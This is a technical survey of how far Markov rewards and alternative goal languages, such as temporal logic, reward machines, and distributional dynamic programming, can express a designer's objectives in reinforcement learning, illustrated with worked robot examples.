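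Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who knows which policies she would accept and must choose rewards for a learner, Bob. The rewards must be *Markov*, meaning they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. A reward function expresses Alice's task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return from the start state than every unacceptable one.

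Suppose Bob is a hospital robot that goes back and forth between two corridors. In each corridor it can keep left or keep right, and the choice does not affect where it goes next. Alice only wants it to keep to the same side in both corridors. Of the four fixed policies, she accepts left-left (LL) and right-right (RR) but not LR or RL.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the discounted numbers of visits to the two corridors. They are the same for all four policies, because the robot's choices do not affect its route. If r₁(L) is the reward for keeping left in the first corridor, and so on, then

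V(LL) + V(RR) = n₁[r₁(L) + r₁(R)] + n₂[r₂(L) + r₂(R)] = V(LR) + V(RL)

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right side. But the two sides are equal for every choice of rewards, so no Markov reward expresses the task. (Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this example, in which the acceptable policies take different actions in the two states.)

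A different argument covers robots whose choices do affect their route. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state raises its value there and doesn't lower it elsewhere, which is why Howard's policy iteration works. Any single change to LL gives an unacceptable policy, so if LL is better than those policies, it must be optimal. The same is true of RR. But if LL and RR are both optimal, then left and right are both optimal in each corridor, so LR and RL are optimal too.

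This proves that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho's informal version of the theorem, that every finite environment has such a task, is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any list of acceptable policies.

The failure may not matter much to Alice, because she can reward keeping left in both corridors and get a robot she accepts. She loses something only if she wants to leave the choice of side open. Even then, she can add the side the robot last took to its state and reward it for taking that side again. The reward is then Markov in the enlarged state.

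### Finding a reward when there is one

In a slightly different task, whether a reward function can express what Alice wants depends on how strictly she defines success. Suppose the robot passes two charging points and must stop at one or both. A reward of 1 for each stop makes every acceptable policy better than never stopping. But if Alice wants all three acceptable policies to be equally good, no reward function can express this. Stopping at both points can be exactly as good as stopping at either one only if each stop earns a reward of 0, and then never stopping is just as good.

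Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a reward if there is one and otherwise reports that there is none. It first calculates the discounted visit counts, which also appear in the linear programme for constrained MDPs, of each acceptable policy and each policy in the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so requiring one policy to be better than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm then uses a linear programme to search for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities.

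The algorithm can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe. A series of single changes, none of which lowers the policy's value, can turn any such policy into an optimal one. The optimal policy is acceptable, so the series must include a fringe policy. Every fringe policy is already worse than every acceptable one, so the policy that the series started from must be too.

The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the length of Alice's list. But the list may be enormous, since the number of policies multiplies with every extra state. The algorithm also works only if rewards can be of any size. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with only finitely many possible reward values is NP-hard, so no fast method for it is known.

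To see how common the failures are, they drew 200 random lists of acceptable policies for each setting of several small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the lists. They could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed from one another in more states, as the corridor example suggests. Designers do not choose acceptable policies at random, so these figures do not measure how often Markov rewards would fail to express a real task.

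Several rewards together can express tasks that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some vector reward characterises it, if a policy is acceptable when each of its returns reaches a minimum. In the corridor example, two rewards are enough. The first is positive for keeping left in the first corridor and negative for keeping left in the second, scaled so that the two cancel. The second reward is the opposite of the first. Among the deterministic policies, only LL and RR total at least zero on both rewards. But a robot that tosses a coin in every corridor also averages zero on both, although it keeps to the same side in both corridors only half the time.

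### The fifth axiom

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between histories instead of policies. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and the preferences also cover lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function u represents them, and setting the reward at each step to the change in u gives a reward function. That reward may depend on the entire history so far, but a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, makes it Markov.

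Suppose a good dinner has a utility of 10, a plain dinner 4 and a walk 1, and the walk delays dinner by enough to halve its value. Compare two lotteries:

- a two-thirds chance of a walk followed by the good dinner, and otherwise the plain dinner now;
- a two-thirds chance of a walk followed by the plain dinner, and otherwise the good dinner now.

The good dinner is twice as likely in the first lottery but comes after the walk, which halves its value. The first is worth ⅔ × (1 + 5) + ⅓ × 4, and the second ⅔ × (1 + 2) + ⅓ × 10. Both come to about 5.3. The axiom requires this indifference for every pair of histories A and B and every first step t. If t·A means t followed by A, and γ(t) is the discount for step t, the person must be indifferent between

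- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B; and
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

In terms of utility, this says that

u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B)

So u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) is the same for every history A that could follow t. If we call this quantity r(t), then u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), the recursion for a return with a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

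They also show that, if discounts above 1 are allowed, the fifth axiom amounts to the more familiar condition that putting the same step before A and B never changes which of them the person prefers. Alice's preferences in the corridor example violate this condition, because she prefers that the robot keep next to whichever side it has just kept to.

The discount in the theorem may differ from step to step, so the five axioms do not justify the single constant γ that most programs use. A variable discount lets the theorem cover several criteria. A discount of 1 throughout gives a plain total, a constant below 1 gives the usual discounted sum, and a discount of 0 ends an episode. It also makes sense to discount more after an action that takes a day than after one that takes an hour.

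Even if any two histories can be compared, some pairs of policies cannot. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its history up to each step is at least as good as the other's. Without discounting, if one policy earns 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another earns 1, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, their running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4 and 1, 3, 3, 5. The lead changes at every step for ever, so neither policy is at least as good as the other.

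### Priorities, risk and keeping options open

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) set a harder test by requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly, including poor ones and ones that choose actions at random. They argue that learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to guide a choice among imperfect ones.

They first consider goals that depend on the expected returns from several rewards. A single Markov reward can express such a goal only if it amounts to a weighted sum of those returns. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities, maximising the worst of several returns, counting how many returns reach a threshold, and maximising one return subject to a minimum for another. The theorem resembles a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi about groups. If a group and its members all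 satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

This is consistent with the earlier observation that, in a finite MDP, a large enough weight has the same effect as a strict priority, because that observation concerns only the best policy, while here the reward must rank every pair of policies correctly. Suppose the fishery agency gives the fleet strict priority and tries a weight of 1,000 for the fleet and 1 for the anglers. A policy that brings the fleet 5 and the anglers 0 scores 5,000, but one that brings them 4.999 and 10 scores 5,009, so the weights reverse the correct order. A larger weight would correct this pair, but policies that choose at random can make the fleet's loss arbitrarily small, so no weight corrects every pair. The best policy can still be the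 right one, and the mistakes all involve tiny losses to the fleet, so an agency that cares more about the result than the principle may find such a reward good enough.

The limit on risk is more serious. Valuing a total by its square root is compatible with the four original axioms. Suppose each of two undiscounted steps can yield 1 or 0. A 1 at the second step adds 1 to the square root if the first step yielded 0, but only about 0.41 if it yielded 1. A Markov reward has to be the same in both cases. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all possible histories in the same order, the return from one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return from the other. Their proof applies to discount factors of 0.5 or more, which covers nearly all practical uses. So no reward can turn a risk-neutral return into a risk-averse one in every environment, although a reward designed for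 one particular environment sometimes can, if each state there reveals what came before.

Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that maximises its average return minus a large penalty for variance. If chance first gives it 0 or 1 and it can then choose 0 or 1, it picks whichever brings the total to exactly 1. They treat this as a violation of temporal indifference that a larger state can repair, but a variance penalty also violates independence. An agent that subtracts the whole variance from the average would refuse a free ticket with an even chance of winning 3 or nothing, because the average winnings are 1.5 and the variance is 2.25. The ticket cannot leave the agent worse off, so subtracting the whole variance is a poor way to model caution.

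Skalse and Abate's last group consists of *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is the instruction that a cleaning robot should always be able to return to its starting point. In a building with a known plan, the designer can list the rooms with no way back and penalize entering them, but the same list may be wrong for another building. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't actually depend on what the agent could do.

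The designer could give the robot a rule for calculating the penalty from whatever map it learns. That would probably work, but the reward would then depend on how the whole building is connected, not just on the latest step. Instructions such as "avoid rooms you could get stuck in" are useful because they may still work when the simulator has errors. A robot that has learned to follow this instruction is safer than one that avoids only the rooms where the simulated robot got stuck.

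### Work, play and two discount factors

Even objectives that each have an ordinary Markov reward may not combine into one. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, discounted at 0.5 a day, and a day of work is worth 0.3, discounted at 0.9. Adding the two objectives gives the following values:

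| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the person faces the same four options and plays again, ending up with the worst plan in the table. Each objective discounts at a constant rate, so on its own it would never cause this reversal.

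Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that the objectives and their combination all satisfy the four original axioms, that the combination is indifferent whenever every objective is, and that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum. If two plans for tomorrow are equally good for play but differ by D for work, today's combined value differs by w × 0.9 × D, where w is the weight on work. Tomorrow's combined value differs by w × D, so the combined discount factor must be 0.9. By the same argument, two plans that are equally good for work but differ for play require it to be 0.5. It cannot be both, so a Markov combination requires the objectives to share one discount factor.

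His remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor after each step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, and starting work is worth 2.70, so the person starts work. The rewards now depend on the past, but this requires adding only one number per objective to the state. With constant discount factors, as here, adding the date alone is enough.

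This makes the person consistent by applying the first day's weights to every later choice. By the eleventh day, work has about 357 times the weight of play, although a person who started afresh that day would weight them equally. Pitis regards this as a strong argument against consistency over long periods, since people's preferences change and a later generation should not have to carry out an earlier one's wishes. He suggests mixing the inherited weights with fresh ones at every step. In his simulation, full consistency gives the first day a value of 3.20, and the person works for ever after one day of play. Keeping 90 per cent of the old weights at each step lowers that value by only 3 per cent, to 3.105, and the person gradually comes to prefer playing every tenth day.

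### What a goal language gains and loses

If Markov rewards are too limited, one response is to look for a more general way to state goals. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms for doing this. They counted one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. They considered only stationary policies, and determined whether this relation holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

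No practical method came out on top. Long-run average reward, temporal logic, reward machines, rewards with a penalty on the policy's action probabilities, and non-linear functions of the expected return can each express something that the other four cannot. (Temporal logic states goals as formulas about sequences of events, and reward machines add a small memory to the reward.)

Average reward, for example, can make a tiny risk decisive. Suppose a robot earns 1 a step until it falls down a stairwell, and nothing after that. Its long-run average is 1 if it never falls, but 0 if it has any fixed chance of falling at each step, however small. With a discount factor of 0.9, a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling at each step lowers its value only from 10 to about 9.9. Discounted Markov rewards always respond smoothly to small changes in the policy, so they cannot reproduce the jump from 1 to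 0. But average reward cannot express a preference for the cheaper of two dealers selling the same machine, because a one-time saving does not change the long-run average.

A parent playing draughts with a child may want to win at least half the time without caring about winning more often than that. A function of the expected return can express this goal, but no way of scoring individual games can, because if a win scores more than a loss, winning more often always raises the average score.

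Some of the comparisons rely on impractical constructions. Subramani and colleagues prove that applying a function to one discounted return is as expressive as assigning an arbitrary score to every possible history. They choose rewards so that each history has a different return, much as the digits of a decimal could record a list of choices, and the function can then score each history by its return. No engineer would want to optimise such a function. Similarly, one of the most expressive methods with several objectives needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 5,000 rewards for a model with 50 states and two actions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive methods in general, but they did not study the trade-off between expressing a goal and computing a policy for it.

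Abel and Ho discussed this trade-off in September 2026. They treat rewards as the syntax of a goal, and the ranking of policies that the rewards produce as its meaning. The merits of a goal language are then the rankings it can express and the computations it makes easy. They list average reward, risk-sensitive criteria, constraints, strict priorities and satisficing as more expressive than Markov reward. The table below lists their judgments alongside the methods described in earlier sections.

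| Goal language | More expressive than Markov reward, according to Abel and Ho? | What happens to dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Yes | Works, with an extra unknown for the long-run rate |
| Exponential score for risk | Yes | Works, but with discounting the best action may depend on the date |
| Constraints on expected totals | Yes | A linear programme replaces the recursion, and the policy may have to randomise |
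| Strict priorities | Yes | Needs one pass for each goal |
| Reaching a target total | Yes, as a form of satisficing | Works once the state includes the total so far |

Abel and Ho mark average reward as more expressive, but the dealers example shows that it also loses some expressiveness. They mark strict priorities as not supporting dynamic programming, although the two-pass method solves finite discounted problems. They list whether satisficing supports dynamic programming as unknown.

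Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, show how far one can extend dynamic programming by storing more. Their method keeps the whole probability distribution of the return from each state, where Bellman's keeps only the average. That alone adds nothing to the goals it can optimise. The gain comes from combining it with a *stock*, a running record of past rewards in the state. If c is the stock and r the latest reward, the new stock is

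c′ = (c + r)/γ

Dividing by γ puts past rewards in the same units as future ones. Suppose a player needs a discounted return of 10, γ is 0.5, and the first reward is 4. The stock starts at −10 and becomes (−10 + 4)/0.5 = −12. The player now needs a return of 12 from the remaining steps, because 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10. At every step, the stock plus the future return equals the original stock plus the whole return, apart from a known scale factor.

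The method therefore suits goals that rank distributions in the same order when every outcome is multiplied by γ. One such goal is to minimise the average shortfall below a target, since halving every shortfall does not change which policy has the smallest average. The exponential score for risk does not qualify because it treats large and small gambles differently. With a suitable starting stock, the method can also maximise *conditional value-at-risk*, the average return in the worst-performing fraction of runs, such as the worst tenth. If there is a stock for each of several quantities, the goal can be to keep them all near their targets, as an animal's body does with temperature and water.

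Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a learning program based on this approach. A single trained version could aim for different final scores in the video game Pong, depending on its starting stock. Like other programs that keep track of past rewards, it still needs the reward signal after training.

### Which axioms could a reasonable agent reject?

Transitivity is hard to give up because someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and could end up with the option they started with and less money.

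Temporal indifference is much easier to reject. A person who had fish for lunch may reasonably want meat for dinner, and vice versa, for the sake of variety. What should happen next also depends on what has already happened when people keep a promise, take turns or share a burden fairly. Rejecting the axiom usually causes little difficulty, because adding the relevant part of the past to the state restores a Markov reward as long as that part is short enough to record, as it is for the corridor robot, which needs one extra bit.

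It is less clear whether preferences should satisfy independence. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on expected totals violate it. Suppose a dirty process earns 1 and emits one unit more than the limit, and a clean one earns nothing and emits one unit less. An owner who has to meet the limit on average prefers an even chance of the two to the dirty process for certain. Now suppose the owner gets the chosen option only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise gets the clean process. The dirty process then meets the limit on average and earns 0.5, while the even chance earns only 0.25, so the owner's preference reverses. The reversal is sensible if the owner runs a thousand sites and the limit applies to their total. It makes little sense for a single site, because the neighbours breathe the emissions of the process actually used, not the average.

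Rejecting completeness weakens the reward hypothesis most. A person may have no view on whether an hour of a nurse's time is worth more than a small loss of patients' privacy. Any reward that covers both implies an answer, and no record of the past can supply the missing judgment. Bowling and colleagues note that other sets of axioms omit completeness, but preferences that satisfy them do not in general reduce to a single reward.

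A defender of the hypothesis can try to remove violations of the axioms by describing outcomes in more detail. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child outright, which violates independence if the only outcomes are who gets the sweet. If the description also includes the toss, getting the sweet after a fair toss is a different outcome from being given it outright, and the violation disappears. But enough detail would make almost any behaviour consistent with the axioms, so the defender has to say beforehand which details may count, and a designer has to give the agent a way to observe them.

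## Objectives written as logic, automata and programs, 2014 to 2026

Suppose a designer wants a robot to fetch a key, then open a door, and never enter a wet area. This goal is harder to write as a reward than to put into words, because opening the door should count only if the robot already has the key. A Markov reward cannot depend on that unless the state records it. Some researchers therefore write the goal in a formal language, and a program can then work out what the state must record and what rewards to give.

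### A key, a door and a wet area

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for describing sequences of events. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking that computer systems behave correctly. Its formulas start from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at the door". They combine these with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four operators for time:

- X a: a is true at the next step.
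- F a: a is true now or at some later step.
- G a: a is true now and at every later step.
- a U b: b becomes true at some point, and a is true until then.

The robot's task is

F(key ∧ X F door) ∧ G ¬wet

The first part requires the robot to reach the key and, at some later step, the door. The second forbids the wet area throughout.

A run either satisfies or violates a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, define the objective as the probability that a run satisfies the formula. The first papers they cite on programs that learn to maximise this probability include two from 2014, one by Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu and one by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues.

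The next step is to turn the formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine that changes state when certain events occur. If the run ends when the robot opens the door, four states are enough:

| Current state | Robot reaches the key | Robot reaches the door | Robot enters the wet area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Has key | No key | Failed |
| Has key | Has key | Done | Failed |
| Done or Failed | Run over | Run over | Run over |

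The *product* of the automaton and the MDP has one state for each combination of the robot's position and the automaton's state. In a building with 20 squares, there are 40 combinations plus the two end states. This is state augmentation again, but the formula determines what to record.

The robot receives a reward of 1 for the move from "Has key" to "Done" and 0 for everything else. A successful run therefore totals 1 and any other run 0, so the expected total is the probability of success. Writing u for the automaton's state, the recursion is

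V(s, u) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(u, u′) + V(s′, u′) ]

where u′ is the automaton's state after the robot reaches s′. On a square between the key and the door, the best move can now depend on whether the robot has the key.

Discounting can change the goal. Suppose the robot has the key and can take either of two routes to the door. The short route reaches the door on the second step but leads into the wet area one time in ten. The safe route takes five steps and always succeeds. At a discount factor of 0.9, the short route is worth 0.81 and the safe one about 0.66, even though the safe route has the higher probability of success. The safe route is worth more only if the discount factor is above about 0.965.

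Without a discount factor, however, waiting has the same value as walking under the recursion, because waiting for one step and then taking the safe route also succeeds with probability 1. A robot can therefore keep choosing to wait and never arrive. Programmers often discount a little and hope that the factor is close enough to 1, much as with Blackwell optimality. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, criticizes existing methods with guarantees for leaving it unclear how to set the parameters on which the guarantees depend.

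### Reward machines

One can also write the automaton directly. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that people have to program rewards anyway, so there is little reason to hide the program from the learner. A *reward machine* has a finite number of states, moves between them when it detects certain events, and supplies a reward function in each state. The key automaton, with its single reward of 1, is a simple example.

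A reward machine can give more reward for better performance, whereas an LTL formula is either satisfied or not. In one experiment, a simulated running robot received a reward of 1,000 for every lap between two points and a small penalty at each step for the force it used. An LTL formula can require the robot to keep visiting both points forever, but a slow robot satisfies it as well as a fast one. A reward machine with two states can also track whether the robot has visited a room an odd or even number of times, which no LTL formula can do.

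LTL, by contrast, can describe an endless run as a whole. F G upright requires a pendulum to stay upright forever from some point on, which cannot be determined from any finite part of a run. This difference fits the earlier finding by Subramani and colleagues that neither language can express everything the other can. Neither language can count without limit, because a finite automaton has a fixed number of states.

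The main practical advantage of a reward machine is faster learning. If the robot reaches the door without the key, the program can work out that the same step would have earned 1 with the key, and learn from that case too. On the lap task, this method averaged 9 laps per run. A standard algorithm that used the machine only to enlarge the state was still no better than random after 30 million steps. But in a test with ten tasks at once, the extra updates raised the average running time from about 3 hours to 23.

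Another method learned each leg of the lap separately and completed only about 6 laps. The agent ran at full speed to each end and overshot, because the reward for each leg didn't account for the turn that followed.

Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that none of this helps if the designer has described the wrong task, for example by forgetting to mention the wet area.

### Endless runs and finite experience

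Yang and colleagues prove that some LTL goals are impossible to learn with any guarantee. In their example, the learner starts in a state with two actions that usually do nothing. One action occasionally leads to the target and the other occasionally leads to a dead end, but the learner does not know which is which. It is certain to reach the target eventually if it always chooses the right action, and will never reach it if it always chooses the wrong one.

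Suppose each action has an effect only once in a million attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the learner has about a 0.1 per cent chance of having seen anything useful. If it hasn't, it can only guess. To be right with 90 per cent confidence, it needs at least 1.6 million attempts. If the chance of an effect were ten times smaller, the learner would need ten times as many. A learner that does not know this chance can never be sure it has tried often enough.

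The theorem extends this to every LTL formula whose truth cannot always be decided from a fixed number of initial steps. For these formulas, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every environment after a number of samples calculated in advance. The theorem applies to "reach the door" but not to "reach the door within 200 steps".

Ordinary discounted rewards avoid the difficulty by making the distant future unimportant. With a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a discount factor of 0.9, the right action in the example is worth only about 0.00001, so the wrong action is also nearly optimal. The learner can easily meet the guarantee without ever finding the target.

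Yang and colleagues list several ways to get a guarantee for logical goals, each of which requires a compromise. A designer can set a time limit or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. An algorithm can report how close to optimal its policy is, although this estimate may be uninformative. Researchers can also give LTL's operators a weaker meaning that approaches the standard one as a parameter approaches a limit.

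### Games that people invent

Most of these papers use tasks that researchers made up. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) instead collected goals from participants, who each explored a simulation of a child's bedroom with balls, blocks and furniture and invented a single-player game with a scoring system. According to the 2024 preprint, the researchers contacted 192 people and 114 finished. They kept 98 games after removing duplicates, unclear games, games that broke the rules and two that were too complex.

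The researchers translated each game by hand into a short program. One part defines the events that count and another calculates the score. In one game, the player throws a ball at a wall and gets a point for catching or touching it afterwards. An interpreter modelled on reward machines can calculate the score from a recording of someone playing. Many games shared components, such as holding a ball and then releasing it. Five of the 126 structures the researchers identified made up almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once.

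Davidson and colleagues then built a program that invents games. It scored how human-like each candidate game was, using a weighted sum of 89 features. They set the weights so that real games scored higher than randomly damaged copies. An evolutionary search altered and recombined games, keeping the highest-scoring game of each kind.

They asked 100 other people to rate a selection of real and generated games on seven measures, including fun, creativity and how human-like they seemed. Generated games of the same kinds as the participants' games did not differ significantly from the real ones on any measure. This does not show that the two are equally good, especially since the raters often disagreed. When a generated game was of a kind that no participant had invented, raters found it less human-like, less fun and harder to understand. In one such game, the player had to throw golf balls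 into a bin but lost four points for each ball that landed there.

The study shows that short programs can capture a wide range of playful goals, including goals that depend on the order of events. It is much weaker evidence that programs can capture goals in general, because every participant had to provide a scoring system and the researchers left out games that were too vague to translate. Davidson and colleagues say it is not obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. In an earlier workshop paper, *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Davidson and Gureckis criticised turning all goals directly into reward functions.

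### Revising specifications and counting without limit

A specification can be correct and still give a learner too little guidance. Suppose a robot must pass through a middle area on its way to a goal, and part of that area is a pit it cannot leave. If it falls into the pit, it has completed the first stage but can never reach the goal. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that looks for such problems in the learner's failed attempts and revises the specification. It can shrink a target or safe area, add an intermediate stop, exclude bad starting points or add another route.

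In one test, excluding a trap from the goal area raised the success rate from 15 to 85 per cent. In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the rate from about 20 to 60 per cent. But it needs some successful attempts to learn from, and it failed when the learning algorithm spread its effort too thinly to ever complete certain stages.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the revised specification also satisfies the original. A given policy is therefore never more likely to satisfy the revised version than the original, so the revision helps only by making a good policy easier to find. The proof also doesn't guarantee that AutoSpec will correct mistakes in the original. If the designer left out the wet area, AutoSpec may leave it out too.

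Other researchers have tried to go beyond finite automata. Suppose a robot must go any distance north and then return the same distance south. A finite reward machine needs a separate state for every possible distance. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language that can store the distance as a variable. The resulting machine may have infinitely many states, but the designer can describe it in a few lines.

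Even a finite automaton may be too large to build, since the number of states can grow extremely fast with the length of the formula. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) therefore train a neural network to predict, from the run so far, whether the full run will satisfy the specification. A second network chooses actions, using the first network's internal features in place of the automaton's state.

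In their hardest test, a program had to complete one errand any number of times and then a second errand the same number of times, and it earned more reward for a higher number. It reached 9 of each in four of five training runs, and stopped at 1 in the fifth. The best competing method reached 2, although its automaton had 137 states and could count to 15.

The theoretical guarantee applies only if any two states of the automaton differ in their chance of success by more than four times the predictor's maximum error. Since all these chances lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 allows at most 25 states. An automaton with 137 states would need an error below about 0.002. Unlimited counting requires infinitely many states, so no positive error is small enough.

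### Is there still a single objective?

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, want to abolish the reward function. They argue that maximising reward makes plans hard to interpret and hard to reuse. Their method maximises the probability κ of reaching a goal without breaking a constraint:

κ(s) = maxₐ [ f₁(s, a) + f₂(s, a) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) κ(s′) ]

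Here f₁ is the probability that the current step achieves the goal without breaking a constraint, and f₂ is the probability that it neither achieves the goal nor breaks a constraint. Among actions with equal κ, the method picks the one expected to succeed soonest, which removes the robot's incentive to wait forever.

This is a Bellman equation, with f₁ as the reward and f₂ as a discount factor that varies with the state and action. The larger change is that the method also stores the probabilities of succeeding or failing at each place and time, which a planner can use to combine plans. If the robot fetches the key with probability 0.9 and can then open the door with probability 0.8, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.72, and the planner can identify the door as the step more likely to fail. That is a good reason to store more than a value function, but the robot still maximises one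 number, with time as a tie-breaker.

The same is true of LTL objectives, since the probability of satisfying a formula is the kind of expected score that Bellman's 1954 scheme already allowed. Reward machines also usually keep the discounted sum. These methods change how people write the objective, and often what it can express, but most still maximise a single expected score.

A formula that joins requirements with "and" does not specify how much each one matters. If a fallen shelf blocks the only way to the door, the robot can no longer satisfy the formula, so it loses nothing by entering the wet area. Or suppose one policy succeeds in 90 per cent of runs and enters the wet area in the other 10 per cent, while another succeeds in 85 per cent and otherwise stops safely. Maximising the probability of satisfying the formula selects the first policy. A designer who prefers the second must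 give the two kinds of failure different scores, limit the chance of entering the wet area, or put safety strictly first.
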